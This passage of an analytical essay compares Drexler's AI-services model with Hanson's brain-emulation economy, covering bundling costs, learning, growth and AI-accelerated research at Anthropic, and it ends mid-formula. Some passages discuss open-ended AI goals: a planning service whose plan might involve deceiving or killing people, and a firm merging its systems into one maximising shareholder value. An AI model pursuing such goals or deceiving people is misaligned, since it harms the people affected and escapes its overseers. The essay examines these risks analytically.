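Drexler's critics expected competition to push his economy the other way, towards fewer, broader systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely discussed summary of Drexler's report, agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

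Shah's reason was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to go from the raw input to the final result. The alternative is to design separate stages and decide what each passes to the next. Early image-recognition software often used one hand-designed stage to pick out edges and textures and another to name the object. Networks trained on the whole task did better. He saw the same pattern in language processing and the beginnings of it in robotics.

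Likewise, a system trained on whole projects could learn to allow for an official's unease about a pier of the county's bridge, even if the written specification didn't mention that unease.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had discussed the services model with Drexler several times. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He used writing the post as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations and reading, that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the post.

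Ngo accepts that a very capable system might have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify those parts, or even understand what they do and how they communicate, because systems that learn their own internal representations already beat systems with human-made ones. Drexler could drop the requirement and count any useful piece of computation as a service. But then each lobe of the human brain would be a service too, and knowing that a system was a collection of services would not help us judge whether it was safe.

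Ngo also argues that people use the same few faculties for most of what they do. If legal, medical and engineering services all have to read, plan and understand clients, developers who build them separately must pay to develop those abilities several times. A single system that learned new tasks quickly, as people do, would also save the cost of retraining.

Someone or something must also combine the services. Ngo thinks the overseer of a complicated job would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out long-term plans, so it would look much like the agent that Drexler considers unnecessary. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, he says, their real disagreement is about how well the divided version would compete.

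In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen criticized a related proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving answers and leaving every action to a person. Gwern argues that the person would become the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, if people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, faster software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. If a human causes half the delay in a trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In a form of chess that pairs humans with programs, human players once added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

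He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to think, and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. In statistics, experiments that adapt as results come in can be more efficient than fixed ones by 50% or more.

The argument about bottlenecks is strong against involving a person in every decision, but Drexler doesn't require that. His services include self-driving cars, which act without asking. A trading service could likewise act within milliseconds and still have a fixed budget and stop when the market closes. The argument about learning is weakened by evidence, some of which Gwern reports himself. He was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned by predicting text, could imitate agents. A system can evidently gain a lot of ability without choosing its own data or acting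 on the world. It can also behave like an agent afterwards, so training it passively doesn't guarantee that it will remain a tool.

### When firms make and when they buy

Hanson thought that Drexler's critics were repeating an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran everything. Hanson writes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that most scholars no longer believe unregulated firms would grow so large, and he refers to the choice economists call "make or buy".

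A car company can make its own seats or buy them from a supplier. Making them tends to be better if the seats need close coordination with the company's main decisions, or if it is hard to write a contract that covers what the company wants. When firms have no such reasons to be big, smaller ones tend to be more efficient. Hanson expects AI to follow the same pattern. He grants that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the software they replaced, but thinks it is a vast exaggeration to conclude that far larger systems will have little internal structure. If large AI firms are dangerous, he suggests first addressing the policies that make technology firms large, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

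The economics gives reasons to do work in-house as well as to buy it. A translation of a finished contract is easy to buy. The work of writing Ngo's essay is a good candidate to keep in one place, because the understanding and the writing change each other, and it would be very hard to write a contract for half of it. Hanson's evidence also concerns the size of firms, while Shah was writing about the size of trained systems. A large firm can run hundreds of separate models, and hundreds of small firms can rent the same one, so we can't infer from the history of capitalism how many tasks a single model will perform.

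The choice to make or buy also arises inside an em, which can do its own accounts or pay Arithmetic-Modules Inc. to do them. Bostrom doubts that modules could work together without tailoring, which is the same coordination problem the car company has. Hanson expects ems to stay whole but sides with Drexler on services, which makes sense if the parts of a mind need close coordination and most tasks don't. He can hold both views because evolution may have tangled the parts of a brain together in ways that developers can avoid. But a critic could fairly ask why abilities that are so hard to separate in a brain should be easy to separate in a machine that does the same work.

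### What bundling saves and what it costs

Much of this dispute is about costs, and a simple condition helps to sort them out. Suppose that there are n tasks to automate, and that a separate system for each one costs c to build. The alternative is bundling, in which one system performs many tasks. A general system costs G to build, and adapting it to each task costs a. If development were the only cost, bundling would be cheaper when

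G + na < nc

which is the same as n > G / (c − a), as long as adapting the general system costs less than starting again.

The essay that criticised Drexler for neglecting foundation models illustrates this with invented numbers. If each task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general system costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion, about a tenth as much. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but the general system is cheaper for two or more. Developers who had automated almost nothing could then move quickly to automating almost everything. That would be a very large lump of innovation, which Hanson thought unlikely.

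The savings in this example depend on the cost of adapting the general system to each task. If that cost were $900 billion, ten tasks would cost $9.999 trillion in total and bundling would save almost nothing. The general system is cheaper only to the extent that what it has learned for one task helps with the next. Drexler wrote just before researchers learned from large language models how much could carry over between tasks.

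The condition also needs running costs. A general model usually costs more to run than a specialised one that does the same task acceptably, because it performs calculations that the task doesn't need. Separate systems, for their part, cost more to coordinate. If each use of the general system costs r more, customers make u uses in total, and coordinating the separate systems costs K, then bundling is cheaper when

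G + na + ru < nc + K

In the essay's example, bundling saves $8.991 trillion on development. Leaving K aside, if the bundled system cost one cent more per use, it would take about 900 trillion uses to cancel that saving. If all the development costs were a thousand times smaller, it would take about 900 billion uses. Specialised systems should therefore do best at tasks that customers order very often and that rarely change. One can read Shah and Ngo as saying that K is large, and Hanson as saying that they have no good reason to think so.

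Developers can also combine the two approaches by adapting a general model to a task and then compressing the result into a smaller model that is cheap to run. According to the essay, the amount of compression would probably vary with the job, since a translator needs much less general ability than a chief executive. Many of these smaller models would come from the same general model, and a flaw in it may appear in all of them. In the essay's forecast, only a few firms would supply the general models, because training them costs so much.

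The same condition explains why the two economies start differently. For an em, G is the cost of the scan and a is the cost of training her for a job. The extra running cost, r, is high because the employer runs a whole brain to get one skill. But c is enormous because nobody knows how to build the skill separately, so employers begin with whole minds. They have more reason to cut those minds down as the number of copies grows. AI developers began with separate products because they couldn't yet build a general system. Once they could, the saving on development gave them a reason to merge those products.

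### General models and specialised products since 2025

The AI industry now combines general models with specialised products. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) divides the companies that sell AI agents into those that build their own foundation models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and those that customise other companies' models for particular uses, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra. Building a model has high fixed costs, while the costs of running agents are mostly variable. Harvey serves lawyers and Sierra handles customer service, so a law firm and a shopper with a complaint may each be using a specialised product built on a general model.

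This is a mixed result for Drexler. He acknowledges that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models significantly weaken his argument that a single system with broad abilities would be too complex. He also points out that developers still adapt these models to focused roles, which improves performance at lower cost.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to come in both broad and narrow forms. A "horizontal" agent handles many kinds of task and keeps one memory of the user's preferences for all of them. A "vertical" agent specialises in a field such as tax or travel, where it should perform better because it has suitable tools and safeguards. These expectations come from reasoning about the trade-offs, not from measurements of how the agents perform. The shared memory gives bundling an advantage that has little to do with training. Someone who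 has already explained her budget and tastes to one assistant may use it for the next task, even if a specialist would do that task slightly better.

The paper takes its title from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is expensive. Someone has to find prices, negotiate, write contracts, and check that the supplier delivers. If AI agents can do this work very cheaply, companies may buy more from outside and make less themselves. That would reduce K, which favors Drexler's separate services. But Shahidi and colleagues set aside AI's effect on the cost of producing goods and services, and a general model may reduce that cost as well. Their argument is therefore more useful for predicting how the boundaries of firms will move than for predicting how many models will do the work.

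Comparisons between a single agent and a team of agents bear more directly on Ngo's argument, but they are easy to misread because a team usually uses more computing power. If five copies of a model beat one copy, the reason may be the extra computing and not the division of labour. A fair comparison would give both sides the same model, tools and total budget. It would include jobs that split easily, such as collecting prices from fifty suppliers, and jobs in which each step depends on the last, such as writing Ngo's essay. If Ngo is right, teams should lose most of their advantage on the second kind of job. A win for the team would show that dividing the work helps, but it would be weak evidence for specialised models if all the team's members ran on the same general one.

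### Broad ability without open-ended goals

A general model can do many things, but an AGI agent in Drexler's sense also pursues open-ended goals of its own, so evidence that general models are winning customers is not evidence that AGI agents are winning them.

Shahidi and colleagues treat Deep Research as perhaps the typical AI agent. Google's Gemini team introduced it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others quickly copied it. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the system searches the web, judges what it finds, decides what to look for next, and writes a report. It chooses its own steps and can handle almost any subject, but its job ends when the report is finished. Such a system fits Drexler's model as an agent that provides a service.

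Some tasks will last much longer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027, since it loses so little by waiting. A year and a half is a long time for software to pursue a goal, but this goal still ends when a lease is signed.

Shah expected unified agents to win, but he gave a reason to think that open-ended goals would be harder to produce than broad ability. In the discussion under his summary of Drexler's report, he observed that every existing method of building AI produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to use those methods to make a system that plans over a very long period. He shared Drexler's intuition that this difficulty was more fundamental than others, but admitted that he didn't really know why. Another participant, Wei Dai, objected that a planning service could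 finish its bounded task by delivering a plan to cure cancer, and that the plan might involve deceiving or even killing people. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the service, which he thought would make them easier to notice and fix.

Competition might also lead companies to choose open-ended goals deliberately. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI recommends or how another carries it out. The company no longer needs her, so it could combine its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

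A company that replaces a hundred narrow systems with one general model saves the same money whether it gives the model a list of tasks or an unlimited goal, so the savings from bundling aren't by themselves a reason to choose the unlimited goal. That choice adds profit only if the system finds profitable work that nobody would have thought to order, and if the profits from that work outweigh the damage from actions the owners would have forbidden.

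## How skill is learned and copied, and how fast output grows

Both economies can spread the cost of training over many copies. An employer pays to train one em and then copies her, and an AI developer pays to train one model and then runs it for every customer. What an em later learns on the job stays with that em, but the developer can collect records from all the model's copies and use them to train the next version.

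### Train one em, copy it a million times

Suppose a clan trains one member for 20 years as a structural engineer and then makes a million copies of that member. The training averages about ten and a half minutes per copy. It would take 20 years at human speed, but a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, would finish in just over a week. The hardware would cost about the same either way, because the kilo-em uses a thousand times as much of it for a thousandth of the time.

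When training takes so little time per worker, a clan can train many ems and copy only the best. Hanson expects ems to want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees. A wider spread among trainees makes the best one better. If the clan trains 100 copies of the same young em in different ways, and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best will score about 125. With a standard deviation of 20, the best will score about 150. All 100 courses of training take 2,000 subjective years, or only 17.5 hours for each of a million copies. Some of the winner's lead will be luck on the day of the test, which its copies won't inherit, so the clan would do well to test the top few again.

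Copying also concentrates work in a few clans. Today the second-best surgeon in a city is busy because the best one has limited time. If a hospital can copy the best, the second-best needs some other advantage, such as a different speciality. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, though in a talk on the book he put the number at a few hundred. In a population of about eight billion, 1,000 clans would mean one person in eight million. He compares typical ems to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Each clan goes by a single name, such as John, and may have millions or billions of members.

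After the copying, each engineer learns separately. If a million of them work for a year, they gain a million years of experience, but each remembers only her own year. They can teach one another, as people do, and a young em can watch older copies of herself in the same job to see how her career and even her marriage will probably turn out. Hanson also suggests that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. But nobody can merge what two ems have learned, because an emulation is, as Hanson describes it in his talk, a black box. One person's music can't be combined with another's memory of a Christmas holiday, for example.

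### What spurs save and what they lose

Spurs do most of the work in the emulation economy, and most of what they learn is lost when they end. A spur typically lasts no longer than a working day, and many spur tasks take only a subjective hour.

Hanson estimates that spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three, which is roughly what an employer would save by not paying for sleep and leisure. An em who works 12 hours of a 24-hour subjective day needs two hours of hardware time for every hour of work, and one who works eight hours needs three. In exchange, the employer gives up whatever the worker would have learned. That hardly matters for a job like standing in a queue, but it matters a good deal if a client expects an engineer to remember last week's conversation. People get annoyed when a colleague forgets what they said, which is one reason Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams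 and end them together.

Hanson's talk describes an em plumber who remembers 20 years of two-hour working days. Each day a thousand copies went out on two-hour jobs, and only one of them continued to the next day. Together the copies did 2,000 hours of plumbing a day, but the plumber remembers only two of those hours. The owner could keep whichever copy had learned the most, but would still lose what the other 999 had learned unless those copies wrote it down.

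Copying passes on knowledge gained before a job better than knowledge gained during it. A designer can conceive a large system and then split into copies who work out the details. Each copy remembers the whole idea. Hanson expects this to produce larger and more coherent designs than people manage today, when one person designs and others implement.

Sometimes an employer wants a spur to forget what it has learned. A spur can audit a firm's private accounts, for example, and then end before it can reveal their contents. Hanson also imagines a "safe" that lets one em trust another's secret reasons. Each em puts a copy of itself inside, and one copy explains the reasons to the other. The safe then outputs a single bit, which tells the listener's original whether its copy was convinced but not what the reasons were.

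### Why old ems retire

A firm can save a copy of a trained engineer that doesn't age, but she will still need training as her job changes. She has to learn new materials and software, and learning gradually makes her less flexible. Hanson compares this to software that becomes fragile as programmers adapt it to particular circumstances. Older people know more than young people but learn less readily. Hanson expects most working ems to be near the age at which productivity in their job peaks, which his summary of the book puts at 50 subjective years or more.

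In Hanson's book, ems retire within a few subjective centuries, but in the talk he says careers last perhaps one. A kilo-em lives through a subjective century in 36.5 days. If the economy doubles every month, it grows little more than twofold during her career, so her skills stay useful. An em at human speed would see the economy double a dozen times in her first year at work. Hanson therefore expects ems slower than kilo-ems to see their jobs change before their careers end.

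Retirement costs very little if the retiree runs slowly. Since hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, an em at a thousandth of human speed costs about a millionth as much to run as a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed. Slow retirees do run the risk that em civilisation may become unstable before they have had much of a life.

### Pooled learning

Drexler objects that discussions of AI often assume this human pattern, in which each agent learns from its own experience, so adding agents only adds separate learners. He thinks developers will do better to pool the experience and learn from it centrally. His example is self-driving vehicles. When one car encounters an unusual junction, the developer can use the recording to improve the software in every car.

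Suppose a task takes H hours of experience to learn, and training on recordings of that experience costs C. If N systems share their experience, each has to gather only H/N hours, and its share of the training cost is C/N. For example, if the task takes 10,000 hours to learn and the training costs $10 million, each of 1,000 systems works for 10 hours, and its share of the cost is $10,000. A single system would have to work for almost 14 months without a break to gather the same experience.

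The engineer who trained for 20 years makes a useful comparison:

| | Em, copied a million times | 1,000 systems that pool experience |
|---|---|---|
| Experience behind each worker | 20 years | 10,000 hours |
| Calendar time to gather it | 20 years at human speed, 7.3 days for a kilo-em | 10 hours |
| Share of the learning time per worker | 10.5 minutes | 10 hours |
| Gain when every worker does one more hour | 1 hour each | 1,000 hours each, after retraining |

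Ems do very well on the cost of the original training. The main advantage of pooling is in the last row, because the systems keep learning from one another after they start work.

The 1/N rule is too generous to pooling in some cases, however. A thousand cars that drive for ten hours on the same sunny day will learn nothing about snow. Statisticians describe this kind of overlap with a correlation, ρ. For estimating an average, N equally correlated observations are worth only

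N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is just 0.01, a thousand systems are worth about 91, and no number of systems is worth more than 100. Developers can reduce the overlap by sending systems into different conditions.

Some learning also has to happen in order, because the learner needs the result of one attempt to choose the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models design experiments, makes this point about computing power. With extra time on one chip, a researcher can learn from each result before planning the next experiment, whereas extra chips only let her run more experiments side by side. A fast em has an advantage in this kind of learning, as long as results arrive as quickly as she can use them. She can do 20 subjective years of reading in a week, but she would still have to wait 20 calendar years to see how a bridge ages over that time.

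Today's AI models learn in the pooled way but work rather like spurs. A developer trains one model centrally, on material from a huge number of people, and then runs many identical copies. Each copy usually handles one conversation or job and keeps nothing afterwards except any notes the provider saves. The provider may also keep a record of the work, and developers can train the next version on records from many copies at once if customers' terms allow it. A clan could come close to this only if every spur wrote down what it had learned and a trainee read it all.

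Most of what the copies encounter can improve the model only when the developer retrains it, so the pooling is not continuous. Assistants that keep separate notes on each user also become slightly different from one another, as ems do. But software can copy a useful note from one assistant to another, while no one in Hanson's scenario can copy a memory from one em to another.

### Growth when factories make workers

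Fast copying also changes how fast the whole economy can grow. Hanson begins from the fact that factories today can make machines quickly but can't make people. A standard textbook model shows why this matters:

Y = A K<sup>α</sup> L<sup>1−α</sup>

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is productivity. With α at one third, a common value, doubling capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. Economies have therefore grown mainly by making better machines.

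If a factory can make the hardware that runs an em, labour becomes another kind of capital. An economy that doubles its machines and its workers together doubles its output, so output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Suppose the economy invests a share s of its output, and capital wears out at a rate δ. Capital then grows by sAK − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate, and the doubling time follows from it:

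g = sA − δ

doubling time = ln 2 / g

Growth no longer slows as machines outnumber workers, but it need not be very fast. In rich countries today, capital is worth roughly three years of output, so A, the yearly output per unit of capital, is about one third. If A stayed at that level and depreciation, δ, were 5% a year, an economy that invested everything it produced would still take almost two and a half years to double.

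To double every month, an economy needs a growth rate g of about 8.3 a year. If it invests half its output (s = 0.5) and replaces all its equipment about once a year (δ = 1), A must be about 18.6, which means that capital produces its own value in output about every 20 days. If factories can make workers, labour no longer limits growth, but Hanson's forecast also requires factories that can reproduce themselves very quickly.

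Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, based on how long factories take today to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. He thinks the main cause would be that factories could make labour as quickly as they make other capital. Stronger competition and the greater importance of computers would also help. He rejects the idea that growth would be fast because ems think fast.

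Growth this fast would discourage slow projects. If a trip to Mars takes a year and the economy doubles every month, money invested at home grows about 4,000-fold during the journey. Ems would also prefer equipment that doesn't last long, since better or cheaper replacements would soon be available. Innovation would still matter, but less than it does now, because most growth would come from adding workers and machines.

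### How good is the estimate of a few weeks?

In the historical argument, Hanson divides the human past into eras of steady growth. He estimates that the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each change to a faster rate took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If the pattern continues, a transition lasting ten years or less will come in the next century or so. The economy would then double about every month for a year or two, until something else happens.

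We can check this by applying the past jumps to the present rate. Growth became 250 times as fast with the change from foraging to farming, and about 67 times as fast again with the change from farming to industry. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives 22 days and 82 days, and Hanson's figure of a month falls between them.

Two jumps, however, are very little evidence for a third. The figures for foragers and early farmers are rough, because nobody kept accounts. The trend also doesn't show what would cause the next jump. It supports fast growth from AI services as much as from ems, so it gives no extra reason to expect brain emulation.

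The argument from factories is more useful because it gives a cause. Its weakness is that a factory's mass is only part of what the economy has to duplicate. A machine shop may make its own weight in metal parts within weeks, but ems run on chips, and a chip plant takes years to build. The economy can't keep doubling every month if the supply of em hardware doubles every two years. Hanson expects ems to construct buildings quickly from modular units, and these buildings wouldn't last as long as ours. That would shorten construction, but the ems would also have to speed up the machines inside the chip plants, the mines that supply them, and the power stations.

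Some inputs, such as land near a city centre or a rich seam of ore, don't grow at all. Suppose these inputs account for 5% of production, so that output is proportional to K<sup>0.95</sup>, where K is capital. After 12 doublings of capital, each unit of capital produces 66% as much as it did at first. After 24 doublings, which would take two years at Hanson's rate, it produces 44%. This would noticeably slow the em economy's growth but not stop it, and better technology could make up some of the loss. I expect the supply of chips to limit growth much sooner than the supply of land.

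### Growth through automated research

The formula g = sA − δ would also apply if AI services and the robots they control did all the work instead of ems, because factories could make that kind of labour too. But Drexler concentrates on how AI itself improves and gives no growth rate. He argues that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that people could guide and monitor the process from outside its central loop without slowing it much.

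How fast such a process runs depends on what the research needs besides thinking. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Researchers look for ways to get more capability from the same computing power. They need labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C, and she treats the two as about equally important. Progress is then proportional to

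√(C × L)

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive but they have no more computing power, progress is only about 3.2 times as fast.

Ideas also get harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that research labour grows in proportion to S once AI does the research. If discoveries become harder in proportion to S<sup>β</sup>, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, then S grows at a rate proportional to

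S<sup>0.5 − β</sup>

Each doubling of S is quicker than the last if β is below 0.5, and slower if β is above 0.5. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months with β at 0.3, and about three and a half years with β at 0.7. With β at 0.3, the equation gives an infinite number of doublings in less than eight years, a sign that some other limit would have to apply.

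The square root rests on the assumption that researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments by thinking more. If they can't, Amdahl's law sets a stricter limit. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for thinking and coding and six for waiting while experiments run. Even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take six days, so research could go at most 1.67 times as fast. A team of kilo-ems would also have to wait six days for the experiments.

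### Can AI make do with fewer experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn's test bears directly on this bottleneck. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI developers work on, such as choosing training data. Each tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the tested models' programming skill did not affect the comparison. The second AI used a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, with a limit of 40 hours of computing.

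They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average per run. In Cotra's model, a multiplier of 2.3 would have the same effect as 2.3 times the computing power, and would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

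Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models have quickly become better at reaching an expert's result with few experiments. Their lead over the experts in final scores has grown at its old pace, with scores relative to the experts' doubling about every 14.6 months. The problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which much research lacks.

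### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

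METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

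A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power for training. Let f be the share of earlier growth that came from software. If growth in training compute stays the same, software progress has to speed up by a factor x such that

fx + (1 − f) = 2

If f is one half, x is 3, and if f is two thirds, x is 2.5. Cotra gets a similar range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Her model uses the square of this number, so AI must have made research labour four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times from internal models, though people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

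Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, which is nearly the situation of an em running at ten times human speed. The tenfold gain for the researchers only doubled the overall pace, which illustrates Hanson's point that speeding up minds does not by itself speed up growth by the same factor.

The bottlenecks haven't stopped the acceleration so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result counts against the strictest models, such as the one that caps the speed-up of research at 1.67 times. It doesn't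 show whether β is below 0.5, because a year of faster progress could happen either way.

### Which research tasks AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was.

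By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The 26% can't account for METR's estimate by itself. Even if that work had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if everything else went at its old speed. Much of the gain must come from tasks that people still lead but finish sooner with Claude's help. As Claude takes over more of the work, the speed of the remaining human tasks will matter more.

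Choosing what to study may be one of the last of those tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later wrote in four areas of computer science. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take, but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches researchers pursued. Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, since an unusual proposal may be better than the ones people chose. But if models can run experiments efficiently and need people to decide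 which problems are worth studying, a laboratory can run experiments much faster and still have to wait for those decisions.

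## Wages for ems, prices for services and pay for people

An economy that can manufacture workers will keep making them as long as each new one earns more than it costs. In Hanson's forecast, this pushes em wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. AI services don't earn wages, but competition pushes their prices down in much the same way. In both economies, people who work for a living have to compete with very cheap ems or software.

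### Why em wages fall to the cost of hardware

Suppose an em engineer costs $1,000 a year to run. Hanson expects about half of an em's running cost to go on renting hardware and half on energy and cooling. Suppose too that a million of these engineers are at work and employers would pay $100,000 a year for one more. Any clan with a trained engineer can then make another copy and gain $99,000 a year.

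Each extra engineer is worth less than the last, because employers fill their most valuable posts first. If the value of one more engineer halves whenever the number of engineers quadruples, it falls to $1,000 when there are 10 billion engineers. Another copy would then earn no more than it cost, so the clans would stop copying.

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the wage for each type of job as the sum of three costs. In symbols,

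w = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Training that costs $2 million adds $2,000 to the wage if a clan makes 1,000 copies, but only $2 if it makes a million.

Hanson specifies two ems because a single supplier would keep the wage higher. If only one clan had a good structural engineer, it could make fewer copies and charge more for each. Once a second clan has a comparable engineer, each clan can win the other's customers by charging slightly less.

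The number of scanned people matters for the same reason. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall below about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time ems of 1,000 people compete for jobs and employers can choose from 1,000 useful mental tweaks. With that many people to copy, most jobs should have at least two good candidates, and a tweak may help the second-best catch up. If an em costs $1,000 a year to run, almost all ems would earn less than about $4,000 a year. Part of what they earn above the running cost would pay for rest.

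Differences in pay mostly disappear too. A surgeon today earns more than a cleaner partly because few people can do surgery and training them takes years. A clan can copy a surgeon as cheaply as a cleaner, so Hanson expects all ems who receive any pay to earn about the same.

A government could require higher wages, but Hanson told io9 that this would put its territory at a disadvantage against places with cheaper labour, and that employers would try to evade the law by hiding copies. With a minimum wage of $10,000, an employer in the example would save about $9,000 a year on each hidden copy. Hanson warned that enforcement might have to be draconian.

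He calls these low wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that populations tend to grow until people can barely support themselves. Most people before the industrial era lived on such wages. Unlike them, poor ems need never be hungry or ill, and a beautiful virtual house costs little compared with running a brain. But they can't easily afford free time, because it takes as much hardware as work.

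### How labour's share can rise while workers stay poor

In the example, a million engineers earning $100,000 a year each make $100 billion in total. Ten billion engineers earning $1,000 each make $10 trillion, which is a hundred times as much in total even though each engineer's wage has fallen to a hundredth of what it was.

Labour's share of an economy's income is wL/Y, where w is the average wage, L the number of workers and Y total output. This share can be high even if wages are very low, provided there are enough workers. Hanson expects labour's share to rise in the em economy.

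Whether labour's share of income rises as workers become cheaper depends on how easily employers can use labour in place of machinery, land or materials. In the textbook model Y = AK<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>, labour's share stays at 1 − α however cheap workers become. For the share to rise, cheap workers have to replace a good deal of the other inputs. For example, a factory might employ a thousand ems to watch and adjust its old equipment instead of buying new equipment.

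Labour's share is also a poor guide to who ends up with the money. An em who earns $1,000 a year pays nearly all of it to the owners of her hardware and power supply. If a firm owned the same hardware and ran an AI model on it, the firm would record a return on capital and no wage. Labour's share could therefore rise in Hanson's economy and fall towards zero in Drexler's, while the owners of chips and power stations collected similar sums in both.

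### What an owner would gain from slavery

Low wages are also why Hanson expects little profit from em slavery. A slave owner gains at most the difference between what a free worker would charge and what the slave costs to keep. If a free em charges $1,100 a year and costs $1,000 to run, the difference is $100. The owner has to pay for guards and absorb the losses from unwilling work out of that $100. A person who could earn $50,000 and costs $10,000 to keep would yield $40,000. Hanson told io9 that high wages enticed slavers in the past.

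The argument is much weaker at the top of Hanson's range of wages. If free ems charge $4,000, an owner could gain up to $3,000 a year on each slave, or $30 billion on ten million copies. The argument is weaker still for the first years of the em era, when wages would be far above running costs because there would be only a few scanned people to copy. Slavery would therefore be most profitable while governments were still deciding what rights ems have.

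Some crimes against ems would be profitable even if ems earned only subsistence wages. Someone who steals a copy of a trained em avoids the cost of training, and may want the em's secrets more than her labour. Hanson mentions torture as one way to extract those secrets, and expects most ems to guard against theft of their minds. He also expects a few ems to let anyone copy and run them for any task, which would give employers unpaid workers without theft or a slave market.

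### What a service costs and who keeps the gain

The price of an AI service can be broken down in a similar way:

p = r + D/N + m

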